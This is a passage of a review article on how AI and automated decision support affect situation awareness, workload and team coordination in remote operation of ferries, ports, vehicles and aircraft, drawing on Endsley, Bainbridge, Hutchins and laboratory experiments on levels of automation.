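# Effects of AI Decision Support on Situation Awareness and Team Coordination in Remote Operations

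## Remote operation, situation awareness and teamwork: what the terms mean

Remote operation means monitoring, supervising or controlling a machine or a site from a distance, through sensors, networks and screens. Air traffic control is an old example, and robotaxis, drones, harbour cranes and some ferries are newer ones. Operators usually work through software that selects what to display, raises warnings and proposes actions, and in many systems also carries out the actions. Decision support is the part of this software that filters or interprets information, predicts events or recommends actions but leaves the choice to a person. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether such support improves or erodes operators' understanding of what is going on. The answer depends partly on how researchers define and measure that understanding.

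### Three modes of remote operation

In direct remote control, a person steers the machine. For example, a hobbyist flies a camera drone with a handset, and every correction has to cross the radio link. In remote assistance, the machine keeps driving itself while a person elsewhere answers questions or gives advice. A robotaxi stuck behind a delivery van sends pictures to an office, someone there confirms that it may cross the centre line, and the car works out the path and drives it. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for machines that control themselves from moment to moment, monitors them and occasionally overrides them. The dispatcher of a delivery-drone fleet enters the addresses, watches the drones fly and calls one back when the wind rises. The same dispatcher may have to land a damaged drone by hand, so one job can include more than one mode.

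The effect of delay differs greatly across these modes. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes another quarter of a second to return, a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels about four metres before it can begin to respond, not counting the operator's reaction time. This is a serious problem when the operator is steering through a gate, but it hardly matters when the operator is responding to a query from a parked car.

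Links can also fail completely. In *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) name network faults, cyberattacks and extreme weather as causes, and note that many AI systems respond by halting, waiting for a person or following a fixed protocol.

Remote operators also lose information because of distance. A driver in the vehicle can feel it brake, hear a siren before the ambulance comes into view and notice movement at the edge of vision, while a remote operator has only what the cameras and microphones pick up. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, regards some loss of awareness, compared with a person in the vehicle, as inevitable. Restoring the missing information one piece at a time does not reliably help. In one of Mutzenich's experiments, people answered questions about driving videos with or without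 a rear-view picture and with or without sound, and they did worse with the rear-view picture. In another, people made faster and more accurate decisions about 360-degree videos when they watched in a headset rather than on a screen. Both experiments varied only how people saw or heard the scene, so they are evidence about the effects of distance and displays, not of decision support.

In remote operation, the team also loses its shared workplace. In *The Remote Support Centre*, Klang, Lindkvist and colleagues (2025) connected three Swedish archipelago ferries to a centre in Stockholm, where an operator could monitor batteries, generators and alarms and exchange chat messages with the crews. Drawing on earlier work on teams, they warn that people who lack a common workplace, common displays and non-verbal cues risk poorer feedback and confusion over who is doing what.

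### Where software can help

The term "automation" is too broad to be useful on its own. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four stages of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Most later researchers have adopted this division. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

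On a ship, gathering information includes combining radar returns with the position reports that other vessels broadcast. Analysis includes calculating how close two ships will pass. Software at the third stage might propose a ten-degree turn to starboard, and an autopilot makes the turn at the fourth. Decision support can operate at any of the first three stages, as long as the person still decides. If the software turns the ship unless somebody objects within thirty seconds, it is no longer decision support, even though the screen may look similar.

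Decision support can be simple. For the ferry centre in Stockholm, Klang and colleagues envisaged software that analyses readings such as engine temperature and rudder angle, mostly by fixed rules, and notifies the operator when one crosses a preset limit or shows an irregular pattern. They concluded that with such alerts one person could monitor several vessels at once, though they had not yet tested most of the operational ideas live. Someone still had to decide which of thousands of available signals the operator should receive, and sorting them proved to be a bottleneck.

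Parasuraman and colleagues argued that these distinctions matter because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An operator who used to plot courses and now checks recommended ones has a different job and may pay attention to different things. One worry is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who has been monitoring automation instead of doing the task intervenes slowly or poorly.

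### Situation awareness and workload

The most widely used account of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who set it out in full in 1995. She divides awareness into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

Suppose an operator ashore is supervising a ferry with nobody on its bridge. The ferry is heading north at 12 knots. Five nautical miles away, ahead and to the right, a tanker is heading west at 16 knots. Perception is being aware of these facts. Comprehension is understanding what they mean together. The tanker's compass bearing from the ferry stays at about 53 degrees while the distance shrinks, which indicates a collision course, and the ferry must give way because the tanker is on its starboard side. Projection is working out that the ships will meet in fifteen minutes if neither changes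 course or speed, and that an early turn to starboard would take the ferry behind the tanker.

The operator can go wrong at each level separately. An open menu may hide the tanker's symbol. The operator may see both tracks but wrongly believe that the tanker has to give way, or may understand the danger but think there is half an hour left when there is less. Experience helps at all three levels because experts pick out the relevant facts quickly and infer the rest, according to Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*. However, experts sometimes miss information that contradicts what they expect.

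*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, records the objection that perceiving, understanding and projecting are too intertwined to separate into levels. Some critics go further and hold that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools, not to any one person. The levels do blur in practice. For example, noticing that a bearing is steady could count as perception or comprehension. But the levels are still useful because they let a researcher ask which part of the operator's awareness an aid has changed.

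Workload is the share of an operator's limited mental capacity that the task demands, and it is distinct from situation awareness. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate it, or by adding a small second task to see how much capacity they have left. On average, awareness falls as workload rises, but the relationship varies between people. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), participants operated unmanned vehicles on a space station inspection task, and their awareness dropped by about 20% as workload increased. But for 30% of the participants, awareness did not correlate with either measure of workload, and for another half of the participants, it correlated with only one. An aid that reduces workload may therefore leave awareness unchanged, and a study that reports only workload provides little evidence about awareness.

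### Awareness in a team

Suppose now that an engineer in another town looks after the ferry's machinery. The engineer knows that a cooling fault has made it unsafe for the ferry to exceed 8 knots for long. The operator, busy with the tanker, does not know this and plans to speed up and cross ahead.

Between them the two people have every fact they need, but they are still in trouble. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness that their own role requires. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) explains that it is no use for one team member to have a piece of information if the person who needs it does not. So the engineer doesn't need the tanker's exact bearing, but does need to know that a demanding manoeuvre is coming. *Human-AI Teaming* uses "shared" situation awareness more narrowly, to mean the extent to which members have the same picture of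 the things they all need to know, such as when the ferry will turn.

Team members have a shared mental model when they have similar expectations about the task, the equipment and each other's roles. These expectations change slowly, through training and working together, whereas situation awareness has to be kept up minute by minute. The operator and engineer share a mental model of part of the job if, for example, both expect the engineer to report any limit on speed before a crossing. If each expects the other to raise the subject, the cooling fault may go unmentioned.

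Common ground is what the parties to a joint activity know and know that the others know. If an alarm about the cooling fault appears on both screens, the engineer and the operator have the same information, but the engineer still cannot tell whether the operator has read it. The engineer may then interrupt at a bad moment or wrongly assume that there is no need to. A short message from the operator, such as "seen it, staying under 8 knots", removes the uncertainty. The National Academies committee treats common ground as nearly another name for shared situation awareness, and observes that some researchers have found the concept hard to apply and lacking in measures. The distinction between the two terms seems worth keeping for remote teams, because people in different towns cannot see what the other is looking at, as they could at neighbouring desks.

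When team members have good expectations and enough common ground, they can often anticipate each other's needs and act on them without an explicit request. This is called implicit coordination. For example, when the operator slows the ferry, the engineer sees the speed drop, infers that a turn is next and starts a second generator. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that implicit coordination saves time and attention when both are scarce, but becomes harder to sustain when people depend on mediated communication. It also makes silence ambiguous, because a quiet team may be coordinating smoothly or its members may have lost track of one another.

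### How researchers measure awareness

Nobody can observe awareness directly, and the available methods measure noticeably different things.

The best-studied method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988. The researcher stops a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens, asks questions about all three levels of situation awareness and compares the answers with the simulator's record. In *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a guide to using the method with air traffic controllers, the controller first marks every aircraft on a blank map of the sector. For questions about the future, an expert must judge what someone with perfect knowledge of the situation would have answered.

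Here is how a score comes about, with invented numbers. The simulation stops five minutes into the encounter between the ferry and the tanker, when the ships are 3.3 nautical miles apart and ten minutes from collision. The operator faces six questions, two for each level:

- How far away is the tanker? The operator answers 3.5 miles, within the half-mile tolerance. Correct.
- Which way is it heading? West. Correct.
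- Are the ships on a collision course? No. Wrong.
- Which ship must give way? The ferry. Correct.
- When will they be closest if neither changes course or speed? In twenty minutes. Wrong.
- If the ferry slows to 6 knots now, which ship will cross ahead? The tanker. Correct.

That makes four out of six, or 67%. Four such stops in a session give 24 answers, eight for each level. The same operator also does a comparable session with an aid that displays all traffic clearly and recommends a course, and after each session rates it on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). The operator gives three ratings, here from 1 to 7, for how well they understood the situation (understanding), how much attention it required (demand) and how much attention they had available (supply). The score is understanding minus the result of demand minus supply.

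| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Comprehension | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Projection | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| All SAGAT answers | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| SART self-rating | 5 − (6 − 6) = 5 | 5 − (3 − 5) = 7 |

With the aid, the operator sees more but predicts less. The total SAGAT score is unchanged, so a researcher who reported only the total would wrongly conclude that the aid made no difference. One operator's eight answers per level are far too few to establish such an effect, and a real experiment needs many people. The SART self-rating rises by two points only because the work feels easier; the operator rates understanding at 5 both times. Any aid that reduces effort will tend to raise SART scores in this way, and critics have long complained that SART largely measures workload.

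Self-ratings have other weaknesses. People cannot report what they have not noticed, and they tend to rate their awareness higher after a session that went well, even by luck. Green and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that SART does not predict scores on objective questions. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes one experiment in which SART scores rose with people's confidence in their answers and fell with the accuracy of those answers. This is a single result, but it is a concern here because a persuasive aid could make people more confident without making them more accurate.

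In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator answers questions with all the displays still on. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when free. The score is the time taken to give a correct answer. Supporters argue that knowing where to find a fact is also a kind of awareness, as the guide *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)* explains. This is a reasonable point about people who work at screens all day, but a remote operator whose link drops has only memory to rely on, and SAGAT comes closer to testing that.

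Endsley's (2021) meta-analysis of 243 studies, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reported a sensitivity of 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM. Sensitivity here is the share of studies in which the method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted. The 94% covers only studies that used SAGAT as intended; across all SAGAT studies, the figure was 85.5%. SPAM also intruded on people's work in 40% of the studies that examined this. Endsley designed SAGAT herself, and the percentages measure sensitivity only if the predicted differences existed.

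Researchers can also infer awareness from behaviour. They record how long an operator takes to notice the tanker, where the operator looks, or whether the operator catches a planted error. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, used planted errors alongside SART, SAGAT and SPAM with air traffic control instructors handling simulated traffic. Behavioural measures don't interrupt the operator, so they suit real operations, where blanking the screens would be dangerous. But they are especially hard to interpret when the operator has decision support, because an operator who turns the ferry in time may have understood the situation or may have clicked "accept" on a recommendation without looking at the tanker.

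In Endsley's meta-analysis, the average correlations between situation awareness and performance work out at about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), a response to the version published ahead of print, showed that this average left out every result that had not reached at least marginal statistical significance. Including all 241 reported results from 38 of the papers lowered the correlation to 0.29. The objection looks decisive, because leaving out weak results inflates the average. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also found a moderate association. A correlation of 0.29 means that differences in measured awareness account for roughly 8% of the differences in performance, so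 an aid could prevent collisions even while its operators understand less of what is happening around them.

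## What theories of cognition predict when AI joins a remote crew

If an aid prevents collisions while its operators understand less, part of the work of understanding has moved to the software or to other people. The theory of distributed cognition addresses such shifts by treating thinking as something people do together with instruments, charts and logbooks, and by tracing how information passes between them.

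### A ship's position as the work of a team

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the theory largely from one example, navigation on the bridge of a US Navy ship. His book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) treats the whole team, with its tools, as the thing that thinks. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of essays on the book, describes the team's routine.

Near land, up to ten people fixed the ship's position about every three minutes. Two stood on opposite sides of the ship with sighting devices and, at a signal over the intercom, read out the compass bearings of three landmarks. A recorder on the bridge logged the numbers and repeated them aloud. The plotter set each bearing on a protractor-like tool and drew it as a line on the chart. Meanwhile another sailor measured the water's depth, and the team periodically compared the result with radar, satellite and other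 readings.

Plotting on a chart spares the navigator much of the mathematics of finding a ship's position. If a landmark lies at east and north coordinates (a, b) and bears θ degrees from the ship, the ship's coordinates (x, y) must satisfy (a − x) cos θ = (b − y) sin θ. Two such equations fix the position, and a third is used to check it. The plotter solves them by drawing each one as a straight line on the chart and finding where the lines cross. In practice, three lines usually form a small triangle instead of meeting at a point, and a large triangle is a sign of a mistake. If the bearing of a landmark one nautical mile away is misread by five degrees, its line shifts by about 160 metres.

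Each person has a small job, such as finding a water tower and reading a scale, and nobody is aware of everything that is going on. The crew works out the ship's position by combining the results of these jobs.

Suppose that cameras and image-recognition software take the bearings, and a program displays the best-fitting position as a dot. The team can have a new fix every second, and nobody mishears a number. But the dot doesn't show how good the fix is, as the triangle did, unless somebody designs it to. In the old procedure, anyone on the intercom could also notice an implausible bearing as the sailors read it out. Taking bearings also trained the sailors. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a summary of Hutchins's case, describes how navigation staff learned to supervise the people below them by moving up through increasingly responsible jobs. A plotter who has never taken a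 bearing will find it harder to guess how one went wrong.

Designers can restore some of this, for instance by drawing the three lines behind the dot. Distance causes other losses. Keller and Bazerman note that experienced navigators develop a bodily sense of the ship's motion, which lets them recognize when an instrument reading or a calculation must be wrong. An operator ashore cannot feel the ship move. Hutchins's book describes in detail how one kind of team worked, so it is a good guide to what to look for when software arrives, but it has no comparison that could establish whether a crew ends up better or worse off.

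### How operators lose the picture

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Long periods of watching make people worse at taking over. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about process plants, with examples from cockpits, at a time when automation consisted of control loops, autopilots and alarm systems.

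Bainbridge cited vigilance research published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person also has no good standard for checking those decisions and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

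The half-hour limit probably does not apply to every remote centre, because answering a robotaxi's query every few minutes is a different job from supervising a ferry on a quiet night.

Taking over is hard partly because physical skills, especially timing, fade without practice. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After months of monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice and be unable to tell whether an odd reading indicates a fault or their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of the process fades too. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had gained through manual control, which later operators would never acquire.

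The operator also needs an up-to-date mental picture of the process, which consists more of predictions and partly made decisions than of raw readings. Manual operators sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who has to act within seconds doesn't have time to. Remote assistance makes this problem worse, since an assistant may have had no contact with a car until it sends a request for help. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator often takes over late.

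These factors contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, sorts its causes into three groups. People monitor a machine less when they trust it. Automation changes the feedback they get, sometimes because a designer deliberately removed it and sometimes by accident. They also process information passively because they are following decisions rather than making them. This passivity matters if, as *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues, awareness takes active attention and inference and is therefore part of the crew's mental work. The three causes call for different remedies. A better screen can restore missing feedback, but it can't make a bored person look at it. Bainbridge also wondered whether people learn less about a process from a display they can absorb without effort. Laboratory experiments have since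 tested parts of this account.

Endsley generalised the problem in 2017 as the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. More automation here means more functions, longer use, more authority or longer sequences of tasks.

Better automation can make a system safer even if its operator becomes complacent and misses a larger share of errors. The rate of bad outcomes is roughly the rate at which the software errs multiplied by the share of errors that the operator misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid gives bad advice in one encounter out of 100 and the operator catches nine errors in ten. One encounter in 1,000 then ends badly. If a better aid errs once in 1,000 encounters and its complacent operator catches only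 half of the errors, one encounter in 2,000 ends badly, which is half the original rate. But if the better aid errs once in 150 encounters and the operator still catches only half of the errors, one encounter in 300 ends badly, more than three times the original rate. On these assumptions, the danger is greatest when automation is reliable enough to make operators complacent but still fails fairly often.

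Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) extended Bainbridge's argument to systems that learn from data. The first of its five ironies, that AI is still not very intelligent, described the systems of 2023 and is largely outdated for the models of 2026. The other four become more serious as AI improves. Learned behaviour is harder to understand than fixed rules, and an operator's mental model goes out of date whenever the system changes. The system's biases and limits are also harder to find. Fluent language removes cues, such as the source of a statement, that people use to judge how far to rely on it. People watch a weak system more closely, and a more capable system weakens that habit.

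That last irony depends on people misjudging their own awareness, which fits the poor match between self-ratings and objective scores. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both beliefs may be right. Endsley accepts that drivers can sometimes see more because they are free to look around, and that their attention drifts at other times. If so, automation makes awareness more variable, and an experiment that reports only averages could miss the change.

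Decision support, unlike an autopilot, also affects how operators form their own judgements. An operator who sees a recommendation tends to anchor on it and then look for evidence for or against it. The operator's judgement is therefore not independent of the software's, and adding a human check may catch fewer errors than a designer expects.

Endsley also points to 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. These accidents are good evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but they can't establish whether automation reduces awareness more than it increases it, because accident records leave out the flights on which automation prevented trouble.

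### What an aid can add

Bainbridge's own paper contains much of the case for aids. She reviewed simulator studies from around 1980 in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulation. In another study, pilots said they planned less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned more, apparently because the autopilot had freed them to think.

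In the optimistic account, routine work uses most of an operator's limited attention. When an aid takes over some of that work, the operator spends the time on questions they would otherwise not ask, such as what to do if the second engine also fails. Situation awareness therefore improves, particularly at the level of projection.

Aids can also reveal things that no operator would find unaided. In a hypothetical centre that receives 3,000 signals from its ferries, looking at each signal for two seconds would take 100 minutes. Suppose one cooling pump runs slightly hotter each week for the same load, always within its limits. No operator will notice, but software that compares each reading with last month's can flag the pump in time for a repair. This does not erode the operator's awareness of the pump, because the operator was not aware of the change. Bainbridge likewise thought that operators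 of large plants needed alarms, preferably with some analysis of them, to find the right place quickly. The National Academies committee, writing about military command, also wanted research on AI that combines, prioritises and routes information for people who have too much of it.

Hutchins gives a theoretical reason to expect such gains. He argued that a person working with a tool has radically different cognitive abilities from the same person without it. For example, a plotter with a chart can do navigation tasks that the plotter could not do alone.

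An aid may fail to help for several reasons. Operators may turn the attention it frees to their phones. A filter may drop something important, and the screen won't show that it is missing. Checking the aid may also take more effort than the aid saves. In one study Bainbridge cites, computer aiding made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer too. She also quotes a 1972 observation that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, which is close to the opposite of what a designer would want.

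Pessimists and optimists about AI aids mostly disagree about what people do with the time an aid saves them. Theory cannot settle that, but it suggests the answer will vary with workload, because a busy operator has other things to think about and an idle one may not.

### What a team needs from its software

A gap in one team member's understanding can mislead everyone else. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) set out four things people need from each other to coordinate, and then asked how far software could provide them.

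- The parties enter a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, to repair misunderstandings and to give notice before dropping out.
- They can predict each other's actions well enough to plan their own.
- They can redirect each other when conditions or priorities change.
- They maintain common ground.

Klein and colleagues illustrate common ground with an Army exercise. A critical event appeared on the large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one staff officer had noticed it, so he phoned to check.

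Software that acts without announcing its intentions does more damage than a display of that kind. In the earlier example, the engineer sees the ferry slow down, infers that a turn is next and starts a second generator. The inference works because only the operator changes the speed, for reasons the engineer knows. If software also slows the ferry whenever a shaft bearing overheats, the engineer sees the same drop in speed and wrongly infers a turn. The operator, who gave no order, assumes that the engineer asked for the reduction. Both now hold false beliefs about the ship and each other, and neither has any reason to ask. After two or three such surprises, they will start phoning each other about every change of speed and lose the time that implicit coordination used to save.

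When ice makes an aircraft's two wings lift unequally, an autopilot can likewise correct for it without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot is close to its limits, and then take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is an alarm set at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues object that such an alarm will typically go off too early or too late.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that an automated agent needs two properties to work well in a team. People must be able to see what it is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. More capable software can make the first harder to achieve. An agent that adapts to its operator's working style becomes less predictable, and the operator may then hesitate to adapt in return.

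In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make when they work together. Language models have since removed one obstacle, because they can state a plan and answer questions about it in ordinary words. They still have to judge when a message is worth the interruption. Coordination takes time and attention, and Klein and colleagues say every team member has a duty to limit those demands. In Hutchins's computer simulations of communicating groups, more communication was not always better. An agent that reports every update could therefore be about as unhelpful to a crew as one that stays silent.

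Small failures of common ground can also build on each other. *I Had to Actively Inject Myself* (Nashit, Fatema and colleagues, 2026) examines distributed teams that included an operator. When the others could do the work where they were, the operator became socially "optional", and unrepaired mishearings soon led to people being ignored. These were failures to hear and see, not failures of AI, but they suggest that even small problems can exclude a remote colleague from the conversation.

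### A port under remote supervision

Jacobsen and colleagues combine these ideas in an imagined port where AI handles vessel traffic, cargo logistics and predictive maintenance while people supervise remotely. Their position paper contains no data, and the group does not appear to have published an empirical test by late 2026, so the port is best read as a set of hypotheses.

Jacobsen and colleagues' first concern is that AI changes how the team thinks together. For example, bad weather might delay several ships so that they all arrive at once. If one program changes the docking schedule, another reroutes vessels and a third reallocates resources, all without coordinating, the supervisors see many changes with no common rationale. When they step in, they may override a decision they only partly understand. Most research on explanation is about decisions the AI has already made. Jacobsen and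 colleagues would prefer software that proposes a schedule and negotiates it with operators, so that someone who knows that one berth is awkward in a north wind can say so before the ships are committed. This would meet Klein's requirements of predictability and directability, but negotiating takes time, which is scarce in a congested port.

Jacobsen and colleagues' second concern is memory. People forget irrelevant details, while an AI system may keep everything and treat old records as current. In their example, the port's AI keeps favouring a crane because of its past reliability and does not account for recent wear. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a crane completes 980 of 1,000 lifts without a fault, then only 6 of the next 10. Its overall record is still 97.6%, but anyone who watched the last ten lifts would call a mechanic. They propose memory that operators can inspect,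 edit and annotate, and software that suggests what to forget.

"Forgetting" may be the wrong solution, though. The software needs to give recent lifts more weight and read the maintenance log, and it can do both without deleting anything. The argument is stronger when applied to the operators, who cannot tell when a recommendation is out of date if they don't know which old records it is based on.

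The third concern is what the port's AI does if it loses its connection to its supervisors. It could stop docking ships, which would waste fuel and cause a queue. It could keep to the schedule despite a worsening storm or a ship with an emergency. Or it could act as a fallback operator, changing priorities and rerouting ships until people return. Jacobsen and colleagues favour developing this last option, with a gradual return to human control, a log that people can question and clear flags on decisions the AI made with incomplete data.

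Bainbridge's argument implies that the better the AI copes alone, the more the supervisors have to catch up on when they return. If the AI does nothing during an outage, their picture of the port is old but mostly correct, whereas an AI that does its job well may have moved a dozen ships and left that picture badly out of date. The return of control therefore needs as much design work as the outage, though this is no reason to prefer a port that stops operating in a storm.

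### Does situation awareness explain anything?

Endsley's account of the out-of-the-loop problem makes situation awareness a link in a causal chain: automation lowers awareness, and low awareness causes late or poor intervention. Some researchers doubt that the link is real. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that their field relies on everyday ideas presented as science, with complacency as their main example. They wrote that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure. They also argued that the concepts resist falsification and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. Applied to awareness, the objection is that the reasoning is circular, because an operator's loss of awareness is used to explain why she missed a tanker, while the missed tanker is the evidence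 that she had lost awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They had a stake in the dispute because, by their account, the critics had also caricatured their four-stage model of automation as "abracadabra". They cited many experiments on awareness, workload and trust, and argued that all three are distinct from performance, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and self-ratings, and that claims about them can be shown to be false.

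The critics are right that accident investigators often infer lost awareness from a crash and then use it to explain the crash. This objection has much less force against experiments in which researchers stop the simulation and ask participants where the tanker is, because participants can answer wrongly in a run that ends well. Bakdash and colleagues calculated a modest correlation between awareness and performance. If awareness were only another name for performance, the correlation should be far higher, but its modest size also means that other factors must explain much of the variation in performance.

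Another criticism keeps the concept of situation awareness but applies it to systems rather than people. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later article by Dekker, holds that it is systems that lose situation awareness. The ergonomist Neville Stanton has long defended this view, and it fits Hutchins's ship well, where the team always had the ship's position although no single member had the whole picture. The view also changes how one judges a decision aid. If software tracks the tanker and alerts the operator to it at the right moment, the system's awareness may be intact even if the operator could not have placed the tanker on a blank map, whereas on Endsley's account the operator has lost some awareness.

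In remote operation, the two views differ most clearly when the link fails. The system's information is then split between a machine that cannot transmit it and people who can rely only on memory. Awareness held across the whole system is useful while its parts stay connected, so a remote crew has reason to care about both system-level and individual awareness.

Hollnagel and Dekker later argued in *The ironies of human factors* (2025) that their field treats the variability of human performance as a liability to remove, although training, procedures and automation all depend on it to work. For example, after a major mechanical failure, the team Hutchins studied improvised a new division of labor and soon settled into it. A measure of awareness taken on a normal day would probably not have predicted this adaptation.

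### Four predictions

These theories are loose enough to accommodate many results after the fact. They are more useful if one commits them to predictions in advance.

1. The benefit of an aid should depend on workload. Filtering and prediction should improve awareness when operators are overloaded, and do little or some harm when they have time to spare. A benefit of the same size at every level of workload would count against both Bainbridge and the optimists.

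2. Operators with an aid should know more about what it displays and less about what it leaves out or handles for them. The gap should widen the longer the aid has worked without an error, and so should the time they need to recover when it fails. If recovery stays equally good as reliability rises, the automation conundrum is wrong, at least for that task.

3. Advance notice should improve coordination even when the software's actions stay exactly the same. Teams that hear what the software is about to do should make fewer false inferences and ask each other fewer questions than teams that only see the results. Past some number of messages the advantage should shrink.

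4. Operators' own awareness should matter most when the link or the software fails. If Stanton is right, their individual scores should predict performance only weakly while everything works. The scores should predict it much better during an outage, and after the link returns, operators should need longer to catch up the more decisions the AI took without them.

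## Laboratory experiments on how much of the decision the machine makes

Much of the laboratory research tests the prediction that people lose track of whatever a machine handles for them. Experimenters usually vary the degree of automation on the same task, measure what participants know while the automation works, and then make it fail. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, which depends on both the stage of work it covers and how much authority it has at that stage. An aid that recommends a turn has a lower degree of automation than one that makes the turn unless somebody objects. Nearly all the aids in these experiments followed scripts or fixed rules.

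### Two early experiments that disagree

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had students make navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They compared five levels of automation. At the first level, participants decided alone. At the second, they chose after seeing the system's recommendation, and at the third, they approved the system's choice before it took effect. At the fourth, the system's choice took effect unless they vetoed it, and at the fifth, they could only watch.

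Participants with more automation perceived the basic facts about as well as those who decided alone, but they comprehended less of what the facts meant for the decision. When the expert system failed, lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss was smaller where people had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Workload did not differ reliably between the conditions, so a change in effort is not an obvious alternative explanation.

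If a ferry operator lost awareness in the same way, showing the tanker's distance and heading more prominently would not help.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, got a different result with a task that kept changing as people worked. They assigned each of four functions (monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out) to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people took part, and the automation failed several times. Automating the carrying out of the choice helped most while the automation worked, but people who had stopped doing that step recovered worse after a failure. When the computer selected the option, participants had lower workload and higher situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. Having the person and the computer generate options together was worse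 than leaving it to either one, perhaps because people spent time comparing the two sets.

The two experiments found conflicting effects on awareness when a machine took over the choice. One possible reason is that the navigation task consisted almost entirely of choosing, so students who no longer had to choose had little reason to think about the facts. In a task that keeps changing, handing over the choice may instead leave people more time to observe the situation. Neither experiment tested this explanation or gave participants a second task that could take up the freed attention.

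Kaber's thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, included a second task, watching a gauge. Thirty people used five levels of automation, which were switched on for between none and all of the session. The share of time under automation affected awareness much less than the level of automation did, but it was the main influence on workload. If that holds in a control centre, making operators work by hand for part of each shift would change how busy they are more than how well they understand the situation.

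### What 18 experiments show together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments, including the two above, in a meta-analysis to test the lumberjack effect, the idea that more automation helps while it works and does more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), explain the name with the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall.

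Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team worked with rankings. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, which was higher if the machine worked at a later stage or had more authority within a stage. This rule cannot rank some pairs of aids, such as a program that fully analyses the radar picture but never proposes a turn and one that proposes turns but leaves the analysis to the operator.

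The team then ranked the same conditions on each outcome, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when there is no consistent relation.

Suppose an experiment compares no aid, a recommendation and full automation, and awareness is significantly lower only under full automation. Of the three pairs of conditions, two show less awareness with more automation and one is a tie, so tau is −0.82 whether awareness fell by a tenth or by half. The averages therefore measure how consistently an outcome rises or falls with automation, but not the size of the change.

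| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
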